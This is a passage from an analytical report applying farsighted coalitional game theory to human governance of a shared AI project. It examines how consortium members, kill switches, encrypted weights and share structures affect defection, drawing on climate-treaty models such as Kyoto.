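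The kill switches matter more here because they can stop an AI that is already running. Forethought would give every founding member's leadership access to them. If any one founder can shut down the data centres alone, and nobody can replace the lost capacity, each of the nine has a veto over the whole prize. Any division that gives every founder something is then stable by itself, so even New Zealand could hold out for a substantial share. If a shutdown requires several founders, groups of that size have the leverage instead. The number of founders required could affect how benefits are divided at least as much as the voting shares do.

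### Who could leave with a working AI

Voting power over a shared AI is also separate from the ability to run a rival one. In Forethought's design, each of the nine founders holds part of the encrypted weights, and at least two thirds of them, or six, must agree to decrypt. The eight smaller founders could therefore decrypt the weights without the United States and try to run the model in the data centres outside it, which make up half of the total. The United States has 52% of the votes but could not decrypt the weights without five partners.

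Forethought explains that the encryption and the kill switches guard against defection by the United States, such as taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. But encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use, because running the AI requires decrypting them. Half of the data centres are on American soil, so the United States could seize a running model unless the hardware itself keeps the decrypted weights secret.

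Different defectors would leave with very different things:

- New Zealand alone would leave with one part of the encrypted weights, which is useless by itself. The other eight could still reach every threshold that counts founders.
- The Netherlands alone would also leave with one useless part of the weights. But Forethought counts it among the countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain, which could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. Its departure might slow the growth of the project even though the vote doesn't require its consent.
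- The United States would leave with half of the data centres and, probably, the ability to train a new model. Those who stayed would have the keys to the old one, but the United States could use the kill switches against them if it still had access.
- The eight smaller founders together would leave with the keys and the other half of the data centres, and they would face the same threat from the switches.

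In the last two cases, each side could deny the other the existing AI. Their position is then like that of W and a single data centre, where neither gets anything from the AI without the other and any division that gives both something is stable. But the United States could train a new model, so it won't accept less than that model would be worth to it.

The proposed ban on outside frontier training is meant to make that option less attractive. All members would agree to it, and countries not in good standing would lose access to AI-related trade. If the members treated a country that left like any other non-member, its payoff would depend on whether it then trained a rival model. If it didn't, it would keep cheap restricted access to the AI, trade in AI products and a share of the equity, so it might lose rather little by leaving. If it did, the remaining members would have to carry out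 the trade ban at some loss to themselves, and they might be reluctant to, just as E and F were reluctant to keep refusing D.

Such a ban also breaks an assumption behind all the games in this section, because what defectors can get would depend on how those who stay respond. The ban is more like a fine that the consortium sets than a fixed payoff from leaving.

Forethought describes the treaty as an interim arrangement, to be replaced no later than five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes first. Members who look ahead would therefore judge each rule partly by the position it would leave them in when negotiating the replacement. The founders would still hold the keys and data centres then, but their voting shares would be open to revision.

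### Selling shares instead of leaving

In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI, and investors worldwide can buy their shares. He regards present arrangements as an imperfect version of this model. In his detailed example, a single publicly traded company, AGI Corp, is based in the United States. Foreign governments and their citizens may buy shares, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% per country.

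A principal can leave such a company by selling its shares. The seller gets money but no part of the weights, the data centres or the staff, and the company carries on with a new co-owner. After the walkout by G and H, W could no longer run the AI. A sale instead passes the sellers' votes to the buyers, so every coalition of shares that could win before can still win, and nobody drops to 0. Selling therefore gives shareholders little leverage over those who remain.

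The sale price helps by giving principals a common currency, so a principal who dislikes a decision can recover some of what its stake is worth. But buyers will pay only for what they expect the shares to bring them. If everyone foresees that a majority will run the company against minority shareholders' interests, the price will already be lower when the minority tries to sell. Principals who care about how the AI treats them, and not only about profit, also remain exposed to that treatment after they sell.

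With equity, dividends ordinarily follow the number of shares, so a majority can't simply vote itself all the profits. Votes then mainly determine how the company uses the AI. This fixed division of profits resembles the fixed shares in some farsighted stable sets, but it is maintained by the charter and the courts rather than by the principals' expectations.

Bostrom allows votes and profits to diverge even further. In his example, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand, and important parties receive the class C shares as founder shares. If class C made up 1% of all shares and class A the other 99%, the class C holders would have about 91% of the votes. Wide ownership would then spread profits without spreading control. Bostrom says both should ideally be widely distributed.

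The effect of the 20% limit depends on the voting rule. If each share has one vote, a majority without American shareholders would need at least three foreign countries. With five equal holders of 20%, any three would have a majority, and the states in which three of them get 1/3 each would form a farsighted stable set. If two members of such a coalition left to demand more, the third could form a new majority with the two holders outside the coalition, so the two who left would gain nothing.

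The United States would have a veto in AGI Corp without owning any shares. As the host government, it could prohibit products, set safety standards or stop the development of more advanced AI models. In the full version of the AGI Corp model, it gives up some other powers by promising not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. A farsighted investor would want to know what happens if the government breaks these promises after the AI has become very valuable.

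Bostrom's answer relies partly on custody. The company would put a significant part of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort. He also mentions a possible technical arrangement that would let some minimum number of parties jointly disable critical hardware remotely. This would work like a blocking minority. If the minimum were four of nine, any four parties could reduce the value of an expropriated company, whatever their shareholdings.

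How much protection this gives depends on how well the host could do without the foreign data centres. Suppose the company is worth 1 when everyone cooperates, and the host could still get 0.8 from it if foreign governments seized the data centres on their territory. If those centres were worth nothing on their own, the foreign governments could together get at most 0.2, because the host would not accept less than 0.8. If more centres were abroad and the host could get only 0.5 without them, that maximum would rise to 0.5.

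Usable weights would also strengthen the foreign governments. If the seized centres contained a copy that these governments could run for a benefit of 0.15, they would be sure of at least that much, however the talks went. In the version with the host at 0.8, every division that gives the host more than 0.8 and the foreign governments more than 0.15 is stable by itself. Moving data centres abroad lowers the minimum the host will accept, and putting a working copy of the weights in them raises the minimum the foreign governments will accept.

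## Would the later defectors do what the first one expects?

G and H withdraw from W's AI because they expect all three to reunite on better terms. Whether they should withdraw depends on what the others would do once everyone is alone. Indirect dominance doesn't settle this, because it counts a coalition as willing to move even if another move would leave it better off.

### A better move for the second player

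Vohra and Ray show the problem with two players and four states.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | player 1 can move to b |
| b | 0 | 0 | player 2 can move to c or d |
| c | 10 | 10 | none |
| d | 0 | 20 | none |

Nobody can leave c or d, so both belong to every farsighted stable set. State b is excluded because player 2 gains by leaving it. State a is excluded because the chain from a through b to c raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 10, and player 2's from 0 at b to 10. The only farsighted stable set is therefore {c, d}. But at b, player 2 would choose d, which gives it 20 instead of 10 and leaves player 1 with 0, so player 1 should stay at a.

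The largest consistent set is {a, c, d}. It includes a because the move to b might end at d, and including a is correct here. If d gave player 2 only 5, player 2 would choose c, so player 1 should move. Neither set would change, because player 2 would still prefer both c and d to b. The farsighted stable set would then be right and the largest consistent set wrong, since player 1 would have no reason to fear that player 2 would choose d, the worse option for player 2. In *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, Bhaskar Dutta and Rajiv Vohra call the optimism of the farsighted stable set and the pessimism of the largest consistent set ad hoc.

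Different defectors can rely on contradictory hopes. Suppose there are two possible arrangements, and firm 1 can break off one while firm 2 can break off the other. Either break leads to the same situation, in which firm 3 chooses between an outcome that suits firm 1 and one that suits firm 2. The farsighted stable set excludes both arrangements, because each firm may leave in the hope that firm 3 will choose in its favor. The largest consistent set includes both, because each firm may stay for fear that firm 3 will choose the other outcome. If everyone expects the same choice from firm 3, exactly one of the two arrangements is stable.

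### One expectation for everybody

Licun Xue (1998) tried to solve the problem by testing whole paths of moves for stability instead of single states. In the four-state example, the path through b to c isn't stable, because player 2 would leave it for d, so player 1 doesn't count on it. But as Dutta and Vohra explain, a coalition that leaves a path may find several stable paths ahead of it, and the theory must again specify whether the coalition assumes the best or the worst of them will follow. Xue defined an optimistic and a conservative version. In the example with the three firms, they give the same answers as the farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set.

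Dutta and Vohra remove the ambiguity by attaching a single expectation to each state. It specifies which coalition will move next, and where, or that nobody will move. Everyone shares the expectation, which must lead to a resting state from anywhere. It is rational if it meets three conditions:

1. No coalition can gain by leaving a resting state, given what everyone expects to follow.
2. From any other state, the expected moves form a chain in which every mover gains by the end.
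3. The coalition that is due to move has no other move that would leave all its members better off in the end.

The resting states then form a rational expectations farsighted stable set. In the original four-state example, the third condition requires player 2 to move from b to d. Player 1 therefore stays at a, and the set is {a, c, d}. With 5 in place of 20, the set is {c, d}. Kimya's *Equilibrium coalitional behavior* (2020) takes a similar approach in a model that also covers games with a fixed order of moves.

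The third condition, maximality, has three versions. Plain maximality requires only that the coalition due to move has no better move. Strong maximality also requires that no coalition sharing a member with it could do better, since that member could refuse to go along. Absolute maximality, which Vohra and Ray use, requires that no coalition could do better by stepping in.

An expected move can satisfy plain maximality but not strong maximality. Suppose A, B and C don't yet share an AI, and the first one that any of them set up together will be permanent. If everyone expects A and B to set one up, plain maximality holds because no other move would suit both of them better. Strong maximality fails because B could set one up with C instead, raising B's payoff from 2 to 3 and C's from 0 to 2. The other two pairs fail it for the same reason, and any pair would abandon a plan for all three to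 share one AI. Doing nothing also fails, since any pair would gain by setting one up. Dutta and Vohra give an example with the same structure, which has a rational expectations set but no strong rational expectations set.

If A, B and C can also break up and regroup, even the plain version has no answer. Suppose everyone expects the AI of A and B to last. B would leave for C if the AI of B and C also lasted, so that one can't last. C is the only member of that pair who could want to leave, and only for A, so the AI of C and A must last. But A and B would both gain by leaving it for the AI they share, which everyone expects to last, so the AI of C and A can't last either. This is a contradiction, and the same argument rules out the other pairs. If no pair lasts, A and B must eventually move to a lasting state where whoever starts the move gains, but only another pair's AI offers that gain.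 So no shared expectation of this kind supports the three-way AI either.

The shares of W, who holds the weights, and of G and H, who hold the data centres, also change. The farsighted stable set that fixes W's share at 0.4 leaves 0.6 for G and H. In this set, G and H overturn the division (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), listed in the order W, G, H, by withdrawing and then reuniting with W on terms that give G more than 0.45. To overturn (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), they must instead reunite with W on terms that give H more than 0.45. Both chains pass through the state in which everyone is alone, but G and H can't both get more than 0.45 out of 0.6, so the two chains require different expectations about what follows that state.

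Dutta and Vohra find a strong rational expectations set for this game that contains only three payoff lists. One version gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) if all three cooperate, (0.7, 0.3, 0) if W works with G alone, and (0.7, 0, 0.3) if W works with H alone. Under this solution, W responds to (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) by offering H 0.3 and dropping G. Under indirect dominance, G and H could ignore this kind of separate offer.

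Even this set fails absolute maximality. At (0.69, 0.28, 0.03), with all three together, W and G are due to drop H and take 0.7 and 0.3. If H leaves first and W and G split its 0.03 equally, W has 0.705, so it won't agree to 0.7, and G has 0.295. G and H are then expected to withdraw together, and all three to reunite at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). H gets 0.3 instead of nothing by leaving before the others can exclude it. Dutta and Vohra's strong test doesn't count this deviation because H isn't part of the coalition that was due to move.

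### Remembering who defected

The difficulty with W, G and H disappears if expectations can depend on how the principals reached a state. When everyone is alone, they may expect one settlement if G and H left a division that favoured G, and a different one if they left a division that favoured H. Dutta and Vohra assume that expectations don't depend on history in this way, while Vohra and Ray regard such dependence as basic to farsighted stable sets.

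Vartiainen (2011), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, shows how memory can end a cycle. His example has the same structure as the three pairs that A, B and C can form. In their terms, the process follows two rules:

- A pair that forms as everyone expected lasts.
- If a pair forms unexpectedly, the principal left out wins over the partner with the smaller payoff, and that new pair lasts.

Suppose the AI of A and B is settled and B considers going to C. Everyone would expect A to win C over, and C could safely accept A's offer because the second rule would make the AI of A and C final. That would leave B with 0, so B stays. The AI of B and C is therefore stable if everyone expected it, but not if B deserted A to form it.

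The same rules protect the three-way AI. If A and B leave together, C wins over B and A drops from 1.5 to 0. Likewise, B ends with 0 if B and C leave, and C ends with 0 if C and A leave. A principal who leaves alone gets 0 as long as everyone expects the other two to stay together. But the three pairs' AIs are just as stable under these rules, so memory doesn't favour the shared AI over them. Who deserted whom also has to be common knowledge, because principals who disagree about that will disagree about which AI is final.

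Vartiainen proves that when there are finitely many outcomes, there is always a process with memory that ends after any history and in which no coalition gains from a single departure. Every outcome such a process can reach belongs to the largest consistent set, so his test is at least as strict as Chwe's. But in one of his examples, every such process ends inefficiently, even with no limit on how long the players can negotiate.

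Which outcomes memory can support depends on what counts as a resting state. Vohra and Ray require a resting state to stay at rest whatever history led to it. They report that Dutta and Hannu Vartiainen drop this requirement in a 2018 paper. Without it, if merging separate coalitions always raises their total payoff, every feasible list of strictly positive payoffs is stable.

### A test that many stable sets pass

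Vohra and Ray argue that their four-state example is unusual. In a negotiation, the parties can get from any state to any other by some series of moves, whereas nobody can leave c or d. In the theorem that Vohra and Ray published in *Econometrica* in 2019, a farsighted stable set passes the absolute test, with memory allowed, if it has two properties:

- Property A: if player j gets more in one state of the set than in another, the set also contains a state that gives j no more than the worse of the two and gives everyone else at least as much as the better one.
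- Property B: no coalition that exists in one state of the set gets strictly more there, for all its members, than in another state of the set.

Under Property A, if j joins a move that departs from the expected chain, the others can punish j by finishing at a state where j has gained nothing and none of them is worse off for it. Both properties concern only the states in the set, so checking them is much easier than constructing a complete process that specifies a response to every possible deviation.

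Sets with a single payoff list pass because there is nothing to compare. Each division in the interior of the core forms such a set. The sets that fix W's share also pass, as do the equal splits among any k of n principals when k is less than n. With P, Q and R, for example, R gets more in (0.5, 0, 0.5) than in (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the second split is the punishment.

One set from the previous section fails. It covers a large principal with two votes and three small ones with one each, and in it either the large one gets 2/3 and a partner 1/3, or the small ones get 1/3 each. Suppose all four are together, with 0.64 for the large principal, 0.36 for the third small one and nothing for the other two. The large principal is expected to pair with one of the two that have nothing, which would raise its share to 2/3 and leave the third small principal with 0. If the third leaves first, the other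 three can still win. If they share its 0.36 equally, the large principal rises to 0.76 and no longer gains by moving to 2/3. The three small principals then each have less than 1/3, so they form their own majority, and the third gets 1/3 by leaving early.

A different farsighted stable set of the same game, in which the large principal gets a fixed 0.1 and the small ones divide the other 0.9, passes the test. If only the coalition due to move can change course, every farsighted stable set passes in any game of winning and losing coalitions. The choice between the two sets therefore depends on whether a small principal could intervene before the large one completes its deal, which can't be determined from the voting rule alone.

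The theorem's proof begins with a false lemma, which states that any chain can be rewritten so that each player leaves at most once and the players who moved regroup at the end. In the rewritten chain, one of the deviators can wait with a payoff of 0 until the last step, when it will accept the punishment. Newton gave a counterexample to the lemma in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (2020), and *Econometrica* printed his correction as *Corrigendum to "Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set"* (2021).

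Newton restores the lemma by adding a condition on coalitions that lose members. How the remaining members regroup and what they receive must not depend on what outsiders had before the break, on what anyone else has after it, or on who from outside the coalition took part. So if one firm leaves a consortium, the remaining members must end up in the same position whether it leaves alone or joins a rival. Newton calls such conditions consistent with coalitional sovereignty. They are natural when coalitions don't affect one another, but a consortium may well do worse when a member joins a rival AI than when a member retires.

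Some of the results don't rely on the lemma. Dutta and Vohra proved separately that sets with a single payoff list survive their strong test. With only one payoff list, no coalition can gain by intervening either. For games of winning and losing coalitions, Vohra and Ray slightly modify Property A and give another proof that uses a lemma from their 2015 paper instead. The correction matters most for sets with several payoff lists in other games.

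### When principals expect different endings

Most of these repairs assume that all principals expect the same continuation. In the earlier example of a shared AI worth 6, principal 2 can leave the equal split and return at (1.6, 2.2, 2.2). Each division is stable if everyone expects it. But if principal 2 expects the unequal split while principal 1 expects any walkout to end with the equal one, principal 2 leaves and holds out for 2.2, and principal 1 refuses to accept less than 2. Neither expectation comes true at once, and while principal 2 stays out, the three principals get a total of at most 3 instead of 6.

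Nisan tentatively proposes a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets that always exists and lets players hold different beliefs. Francis Bloch and Anne van den Nouweland study differing expectations among farsighted players in *Farsighted Stability with Heterogeneous Expectations* (2020). Allowing expectations to differ suits new consortia better, because their members have no past walkouts from which to learn the likely terms of return. But it weakens the prediction, because a defection that one shared expectation would rule out may be worthwhile under the defector's own.

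### Counting the payoffs along the way

The stalemate between principals 1 and 2 shows a second gap. Models in which players receive payoffs only once leave out how long a walkout lasts. In Konishi and Ray's *Coalition formation as a dynamic process* (2003), payoffs accumulate over time. In each period, the players receive the payoffs of the current state, and a coalition may then change the state for the next period. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures patience, so a payoff of 1 next period is worth δ now.

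In Konishi and Ray's model, a process gives the probability of each move from each state, and everyone knows these probabilities. The process is an equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, a coalition moves only if each member's discounted stream of payoffs is at least as high from the new state as from the old one, and the coalition has no other move that all its members strictly prefer. Second, the state must change whenever some coalition would strictly gain by changing it. Konishi and Ray prove that an equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many states, although it may involve random moves or endless cycles.

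One of Konishi and Ray's examples resembles D's walkout. Three players get 2 each per period if they stay together. Players 1 and 2 could leave together and get 3 each, or players 2 and 3 could leave together, with player 2 getting 4 and player 3 getting 1. Any other coalition gets 0. Player 1 won't leave with player 2, because player 2 would then desert it for player 3. In the equilibrium Konishi and Ray describe, player 2 leaves alone, gets 0 for one period, and then joins player 3 for good. Leaving beats staying only if player 2 is patient enough that 4δ > 2, which means a discount factor δ above one half.

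For patient players who can't affect outsiders' payoffs, Konishi and Ray also find that if a process without randomness always ends at the same state, that state must be in the core. Almost every core state is the end of some such process. The exceptions are core states that some coalition could leave with at least one member gaining and none losing. If a process has several possible resting states, some can be outside the core, but only if they are in the largest consistent set.

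For A, B and C, the model's result depends on patience. If each pair's AI lasts one period before the next pair in the cycle replaces it, B's payoffs after joining C are 3, 0 and 2, repeating in that order. Staying with A for one more period delays that sequence, and B gains by moving at once only if δ is below one half. Impatient principals therefore leave the three-way AI and change partners forever. They average 5/3 per period, more than the 1.5 they had before, as long as changing partners doesn't reduce their payoffs. More patient principals won't keep this cycle going, so an equilibrium needs some other pattern, perhaps with random moves.

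*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) extends the model to agreements that contain smaller agreements. The members of each new agreement share the surplus it creates compared with the state without it. Heitzig proves that once everyone is in one agreement, they stay there, and that no other state lasts, whatever the discount factor. The proof requires every signatory to get a strictly positive share of a surplus. The three-way AI of A, B and C has no surplus to share, because it gives them 4.5 in total, less than the 5 that each pair gets.

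Even where the surplus exists, the principals may never reach full cooperation. Heitzig finds that they reach it if they are very impatient, or if there are only three of them, but at moderate discount factors they can fail to. He does not settle what happens among very patient players who share surpluses in this way and can each cancel an agreement alone. Principals who start with separate AIs may therefore have more trouble setting up a shared one than keeping it.

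### A lead that the others can't undo

D could come back after its walkout, and A could win C back from B. A defector's separate AI might instead get so far ahead that nobody can respond. A small model, made for this report with invented numbers, shows how these possibilities change the decision to leave.

The three-way AI gives A 1.5 in each period. If A leaves, its own AI gives it only 1 per period at first. If B and C don't stop A within n periods, its lead becomes permanent, and it gets 2.2 in every later period whatever they do. In each period before then, B and C stop A with probability r, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips, and A then gets 0 forever. A's discount factor is 0.9.

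Let w(k) be the constant payoff per period that would be worth as much to A as its position with k periods to go. Then w(0) = 2.2, and for each earlier period

w(k) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 − r) × w(k − 1).

A leaves if w(n) is greater than 1.5. For example, if the lead takes one period and r is 20%, then w(1) = 0.1 + 0.72 × 2.2 = 1.68, so A leaves.

| Periods until the lead is permanent | Chance of stopping A, per period, needed to keep it in |
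|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 9 or more | none |

If A's lead takes many periods to build, B and C need little policing to deter it, because they have many chances to stop A and A waits longer for the reward. They may have only one chance to react if the lead builds quickly. They can improve that chance by monitoring A's computing power or holding switches that work immediately, or they can pay A more to stay. A is harder to deter when it is more patient. When the lead takes three periods, B and C need a 12% chance of stopping A in each period if A values future periods as much as the present one, instead of 8%. With that much patience, no delay is long enough to deter A by itself.

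A theory that counts only final states must assign one payoff to A's solo AI. The three-way AI is in the largest consistent set if that payoff is 1 but not if it is 2.2. Neither result depends on n or r. Listing the permanent lead as a separate state would help, but a chain of moves still wouldn't show whether A finishes before B and C react. Nobody can leave the permanent lead, as with c and d in the four-state example, so Vohra and Ray's reason for treating that example as unusual no longer applies. It therefore matters again whether B and C would carry out their threat when the time came.

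A's expectations about B and C can also determine whether A leaves. Suppose the lead takes three periods and r is 20%. Leaving is then worth 1.04 per period to A, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying, so A stays. But if A thinks there is a 10% chance in each period that B or C will leave, get a permanent lead and reduce A to 0, staying is worth 0.15/(1 − 0.81) = 0.79. A then leaves, although leaving is worth no more than before. If B and C have the same options and the same suspicion, they will leave too.

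## What if those who leave still benefit from the shared AI?

When G and H withdrew from W's AI, all three ended up with nothing. But some benefits of a shared AI still reach those who leave. If a consortium publishes its safety research, or finds a dangerous flaw before rival developers run into it, a country that has left still benefits but no longer pays. Economists call this free riding. It also weakens climate treaties, because a country that leaves one still gains from the emission cuts of those that stay.

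The examples so far assumed that a coalition's payoffs depend only on its own members. Game theorists drop this assumption by using a partition function, which gives each coalition a separate total for every way the outsiders might group themselves. A leaver's payoff then depends on what the others do next. *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2010) describes two conventional guesses that myopic theories make about those left behind: either they don't move, or they split up and act alone. A farsighted leaver instead works out what the remaining members would want to do. Economists have studied chains of exit most directly in models of climate treaties.

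### Ten identical principals

The payoffs in the following model have the form common in that literature, but the numbers are this report's own. Each of n principals decides how much effort to put into making AI safe. Each principal's payoff is the total effort of all n minus half the square of its own effort. A group of k principals runs a joint project, and the others act alone.

One more unit of effort by a member gives one unit of benefit to each of the k members, so the group raises each member's effort to k. An outsider counts only its own gain and exerts 1. Total effort is then k² + n − k. After subtracting costs of k²/2 and 1/2, the payoffs are:

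- n + k²/2 − k for a member
- n + k² − k − 1/2 for an outsider

On the myopic test, a member leaves a group of k if it would do better outside while the other k − 1 carry on. The gain from leaving is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which is negative for a group of two, zero for three and positive for larger groups. So at most three principals stay together, however many there are. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, find a similar result for the main model in the treaty literature. With five or more countries, the only stable treaties have two, three or four signatories.

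A farsighted member considers where the exits would stop. The table shows this for ten principals, assuming members leave one at a time, everyone sees them leave, nobody returns, and indifferent members stay.

| Group size | Member's payoff | Leaver's payoff if the others carry on | Size at which exits stop | Leaver's final payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | nobody cooperates | 9.5 | stays |
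| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 2 | 11.5 | stays (tie) |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 3 | 15.5 | leaves |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 3 | 15.5 | stays |
| 6 | 22 | 29.5 | 5 | 29.5 | leaves |
| 7 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 5 | 29.5 | leaves |
| 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 5 | 29.5 | stays |
| 9 | 41.5 | 65.5 | 8 | 65.5 | leaves |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 8 | 65.5 | leaves |

In the group of five, each member gets 17.5 and would get 21.5 by leaving if the other four stayed together. But those four would get 14 each, and any of them could get 15.5 by leaving, so one of them leaves too. The last three get 11.5 each, and any of them would get exactly 11.5 outside, so they stay. The first leaver therefore ends up with 15.5, less than the 17.5 it had before, so the group of five is stable.

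Eight principals also stay together, because an exit would shrink the group to five. Groups of nine or ten do not, because the exits would stop at eight, where an outsider gets 65.5. Two of the ten therefore leave, and total effort is 66, compared with 100 if all ten cooperated and 16 if only three did.

In larger populations, the next stable sizes are 12 and 18. As the sizes grow, each becomes about 1.4 times the one before, because a member of a group of k roughly compares k²/2 with s², where s is the size at which the exits would stop. With foresight, about 70% or more of the principals therefore stay together, however many there are.

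The exact sizes depend on how the tie at three is broken. If an indifferent member leaves instead of staying, a group of three shrinks to two. A member who leaves a group of four then ends with 11.5 instead of 15.5, so four becomes stable, and the stable sizes change from 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 to 2, 4, 6, 9 and 14. Nine of the ten principals now stay together instead of eight, but a previously stable group of eight shrinks to six. Any disadvantage to membership, however small, would break the tie this way, so the pattern is more reliable than the particular numbers.

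The model also doesn't determine which two of the ten leave. Everyone would rather be one of the two who get 65.5 than one of the eight who get 34. If three leave at the same time, seven remain, and the group then shrinks to five.

### The Kyoto Protocol

*On the farsighted stability of the Kyoto Protocol* (Eyckmans, 2001) applied this reasoning to the 1997 agreement in which industrialised countries promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Eyckmans adapted RICE, a model of the world economy and climate with six regions, and treated the United States, Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union as the signatories. Members leave one at a time and can't return. Each exit in a chain must immediately benefit the leaver, and the first leaver compares its payoff under the treaty with its payoff at the end of the chain.

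These are the results without payments between the signatories, in billions of 1990 dollars of discounted lifetime consumption. The last column shows where the exits stop, based on Eyckmans's figures.

| Region | Treaty holds | Region leaves, other three carry on | Region leaves, others follow if they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 111,469 | 111,483 | 111,398 |
| Japan | 61,341 | 61,345 | 61,277 |
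| European Union | 147,034 | 146,968 | 146,881 |
| Former Soviet Union | 34,896 | 34,992 | 34,966 |

Three of the four members would leave the treaty if they expected the others to carry on. If they foresaw how the others would respond, only the former Soviet Union would leave. If the United States left, for example, the former Soviet Union would follow, Japan would then abandon the only other remaining member, the European Union, and the United States would lose 71 billion compared with staying. The former Soviet Union gains from leaving even if the whole treaty collapses. The joint plan assigns it large emissions cuts because it can make them cheaply, but it places little value on the result.

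Emissions trading changes who wants to leave. The United States and the former Soviet Union become net sellers of permits over the whole period, and both prefer the treaty. Japan and the European Union have to pay them for permits, and both would leave under the myopic test. With foresight, only Japan leaves, and the remaining three form a stable treaty. The European Union would gain at first by leaving too, but the former Soviet Union would then follow, making the European Union worse off than if it had stayed.

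The gains from leaving are small. After the former Soviet Union leaves the treaty without trading, the rest collapses because the United States gains 4 billion on 111,394 by leaving, and Japan then gains 1 billion on 61,276. Eyckmans acknowledges that uncertainty about costs and damages seriously affects his conclusions. He also had to raise the damage estimates and lower the discount rate from 3% to 1% before the four regions would choose the Kyoto targets for themselves.

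The United States rejected the protocol in March 2001, two months after the paper's date. In both versions of the simulation, it would lose by leaving, and at least one other signatory would follow it out. But Japan, Russia and the European Union all ratified it, and it took effect in 2005. Governments evidently weighed things the simulation leaves out, such as domestic politics and the value of being seen to keep a promise.

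### More regions, and an assumption about free riding

*Toward Farsightedly Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Osmani, 2011) uses payoffs of the same form as the ten-principal model, with a different benefit and cost for each of 16 world regions. These benefits and costs are estimates for 2005 from another climate-economy model, FUND. A computer search finds 56 coalitions in which every member does at least as well as it would if nobody cooperated. Of these, 28 are farsightedly stable by Osmani's definition.

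The largest stable coalition has six members: the United States, China, South America, Southeast Asia, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. It cuts 97% more emissions than the best coalition that passes the myopic test, which consists of the United States, China and North Africa. A second coalition of five regions can exist alongside it, in which case 11 of the 16 regions cooperate. Full cooperation would still cut almost four times as many emissions as these two coalitions together.

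These seemingly encouraging figures for foresight depend on Osmani's assumption that nobody free rides. Osmani bases this on experiments in which one person's free riding led others to do the same, but notes that the experiments were not about countries. In the model, free riding is profitable in all 56 coalitions with at least four members. The published parameters imply, for example, that sub-Saharan Africa would gain about 35 million dollars a year by leaving the coalition of six if the other five carried on. The ten-principal model is used to calculate whether their later exits would deter it from leaving, whereas Osmani assumes that they would. The 28 coalitions are therefore safe from members who want a better coalition, but this doesn't show that they are safe from members who want to stop paying.

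### Principals who differ

Real principals differ, and one member with less at stake can break up a group that would otherwise hold. In the model, five identical principals stay together. Suppose instead that one, Z, values everyone's effort only half as much as the others do. The group then chooses an effort of 4.5 per member. Z's benefit is half of the total effort of 22.5, and subtracting about 10.1 for its own effort leaves 1.1. Z would get 2.1 if the whole group collapsed, so the prospect of later exits can't deter it from leaving. The former Soviet Union is in the same position. Once Z leaves, one of the other four leaves too.

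Payments to Z could help, but Eyckmans's trading results suggest they may only move the problem to those who pay. Differences do not always do such damage. In *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, certain kinds of difference between countries don't affect the number or sizes of coalitions, and the coalitions are much larger than the myopic test allows.

The model treats principals as identical, which is probably its least suitable assumption when applied to a shared AI, whose principals are likely to differ a great deal. A state with a leading AI industry would do much of the work, as the former Soviet Union would in the first Kyoto simulation, and may think it could manage the risks alone.

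### Exits that nobody sees, or sees too late

The threat of further exits deters the first one only if the others would notice it. Suppose one of the eight members secretly cuts its effort from 8 to 1 while the rest continue as before. Total effort falls from 66 to 59, but the member's cost falls from 32 to 0.5, so its payoff rises from 34 to 58.5. A member of a group of any size gains by cheating like this, so if nobody could observe effort, even a pair would break down.

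A state can't leave a consortium secretly, and its partners can count the money and computing power it contributes. They would find it harder to tell whether it had kept its best researchers for a national project or held back reports of its own AI accidents. The assumption that partners can observe exit therefore suits a project with a pooled budget better than a promise by separate laboratories to work on safety.

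A delay before the others react also weakens the threat. A member who leaves the group of eight gets 51.5 until the others react and 29.5 after the group has fallen to five. If the group falls to five all at once, leaving is worthwhile when the delay lasts more than about a fifth of the period the leaver cares about. *Dynamic effects on the stability of international environmental agreements* (de Zeeuw, 2008) adds the gradual adjustment of emissions to a model of farsighted countries. Large treaties can still be stable in that model, but only if the costs of emissions are small relative to the costs of cutting them. If the same is true of AI, foresight would help cooperation least when AI is most dangerous.

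### Leaving together and coming back

The list of stable sizes doesn't change if several members can leave at once and then act separately. If such a group left the eight, at most five members would remain, and those who left would end with no more than 29.5 each. But the two principals who leave the ten could set up a joint project and exert 2 each. They would then get 66 each instead of 65.5, and the eight would get 36 each instead of 34. Ray and Vohra's *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (2001) studies binding agreements of this kind. Each coalition correctly predicts how everyone else will group themselves when it forms, and in their simple model this leads to exactly one arrangement.

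Allowing principals to return changes much more. The eight could use D's tactic against the two free riders, leaving one after another until everyone is alone with 9.5. All ten then unite and get 50 each. Each member has at most 34 when it leaves, so it ends up better off. The free riders can't stop their payoffs from falling from 65.5 to 9.5, and from there they accept 50.

Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, proves that full cooperation with equal shares is by itself a farsighted stable set in games where the players are identical, members of larger coalitions get less than members of smaller ones, and full cooperation gives the highest total payoff. The ten-principal model meets all three conditions, because everyone benefits equally from the total effort while members of larger groups contribute more to it. Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition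 Formation*, had already argued that the efficient arrangement is stable when coalitions can merge and split freely.

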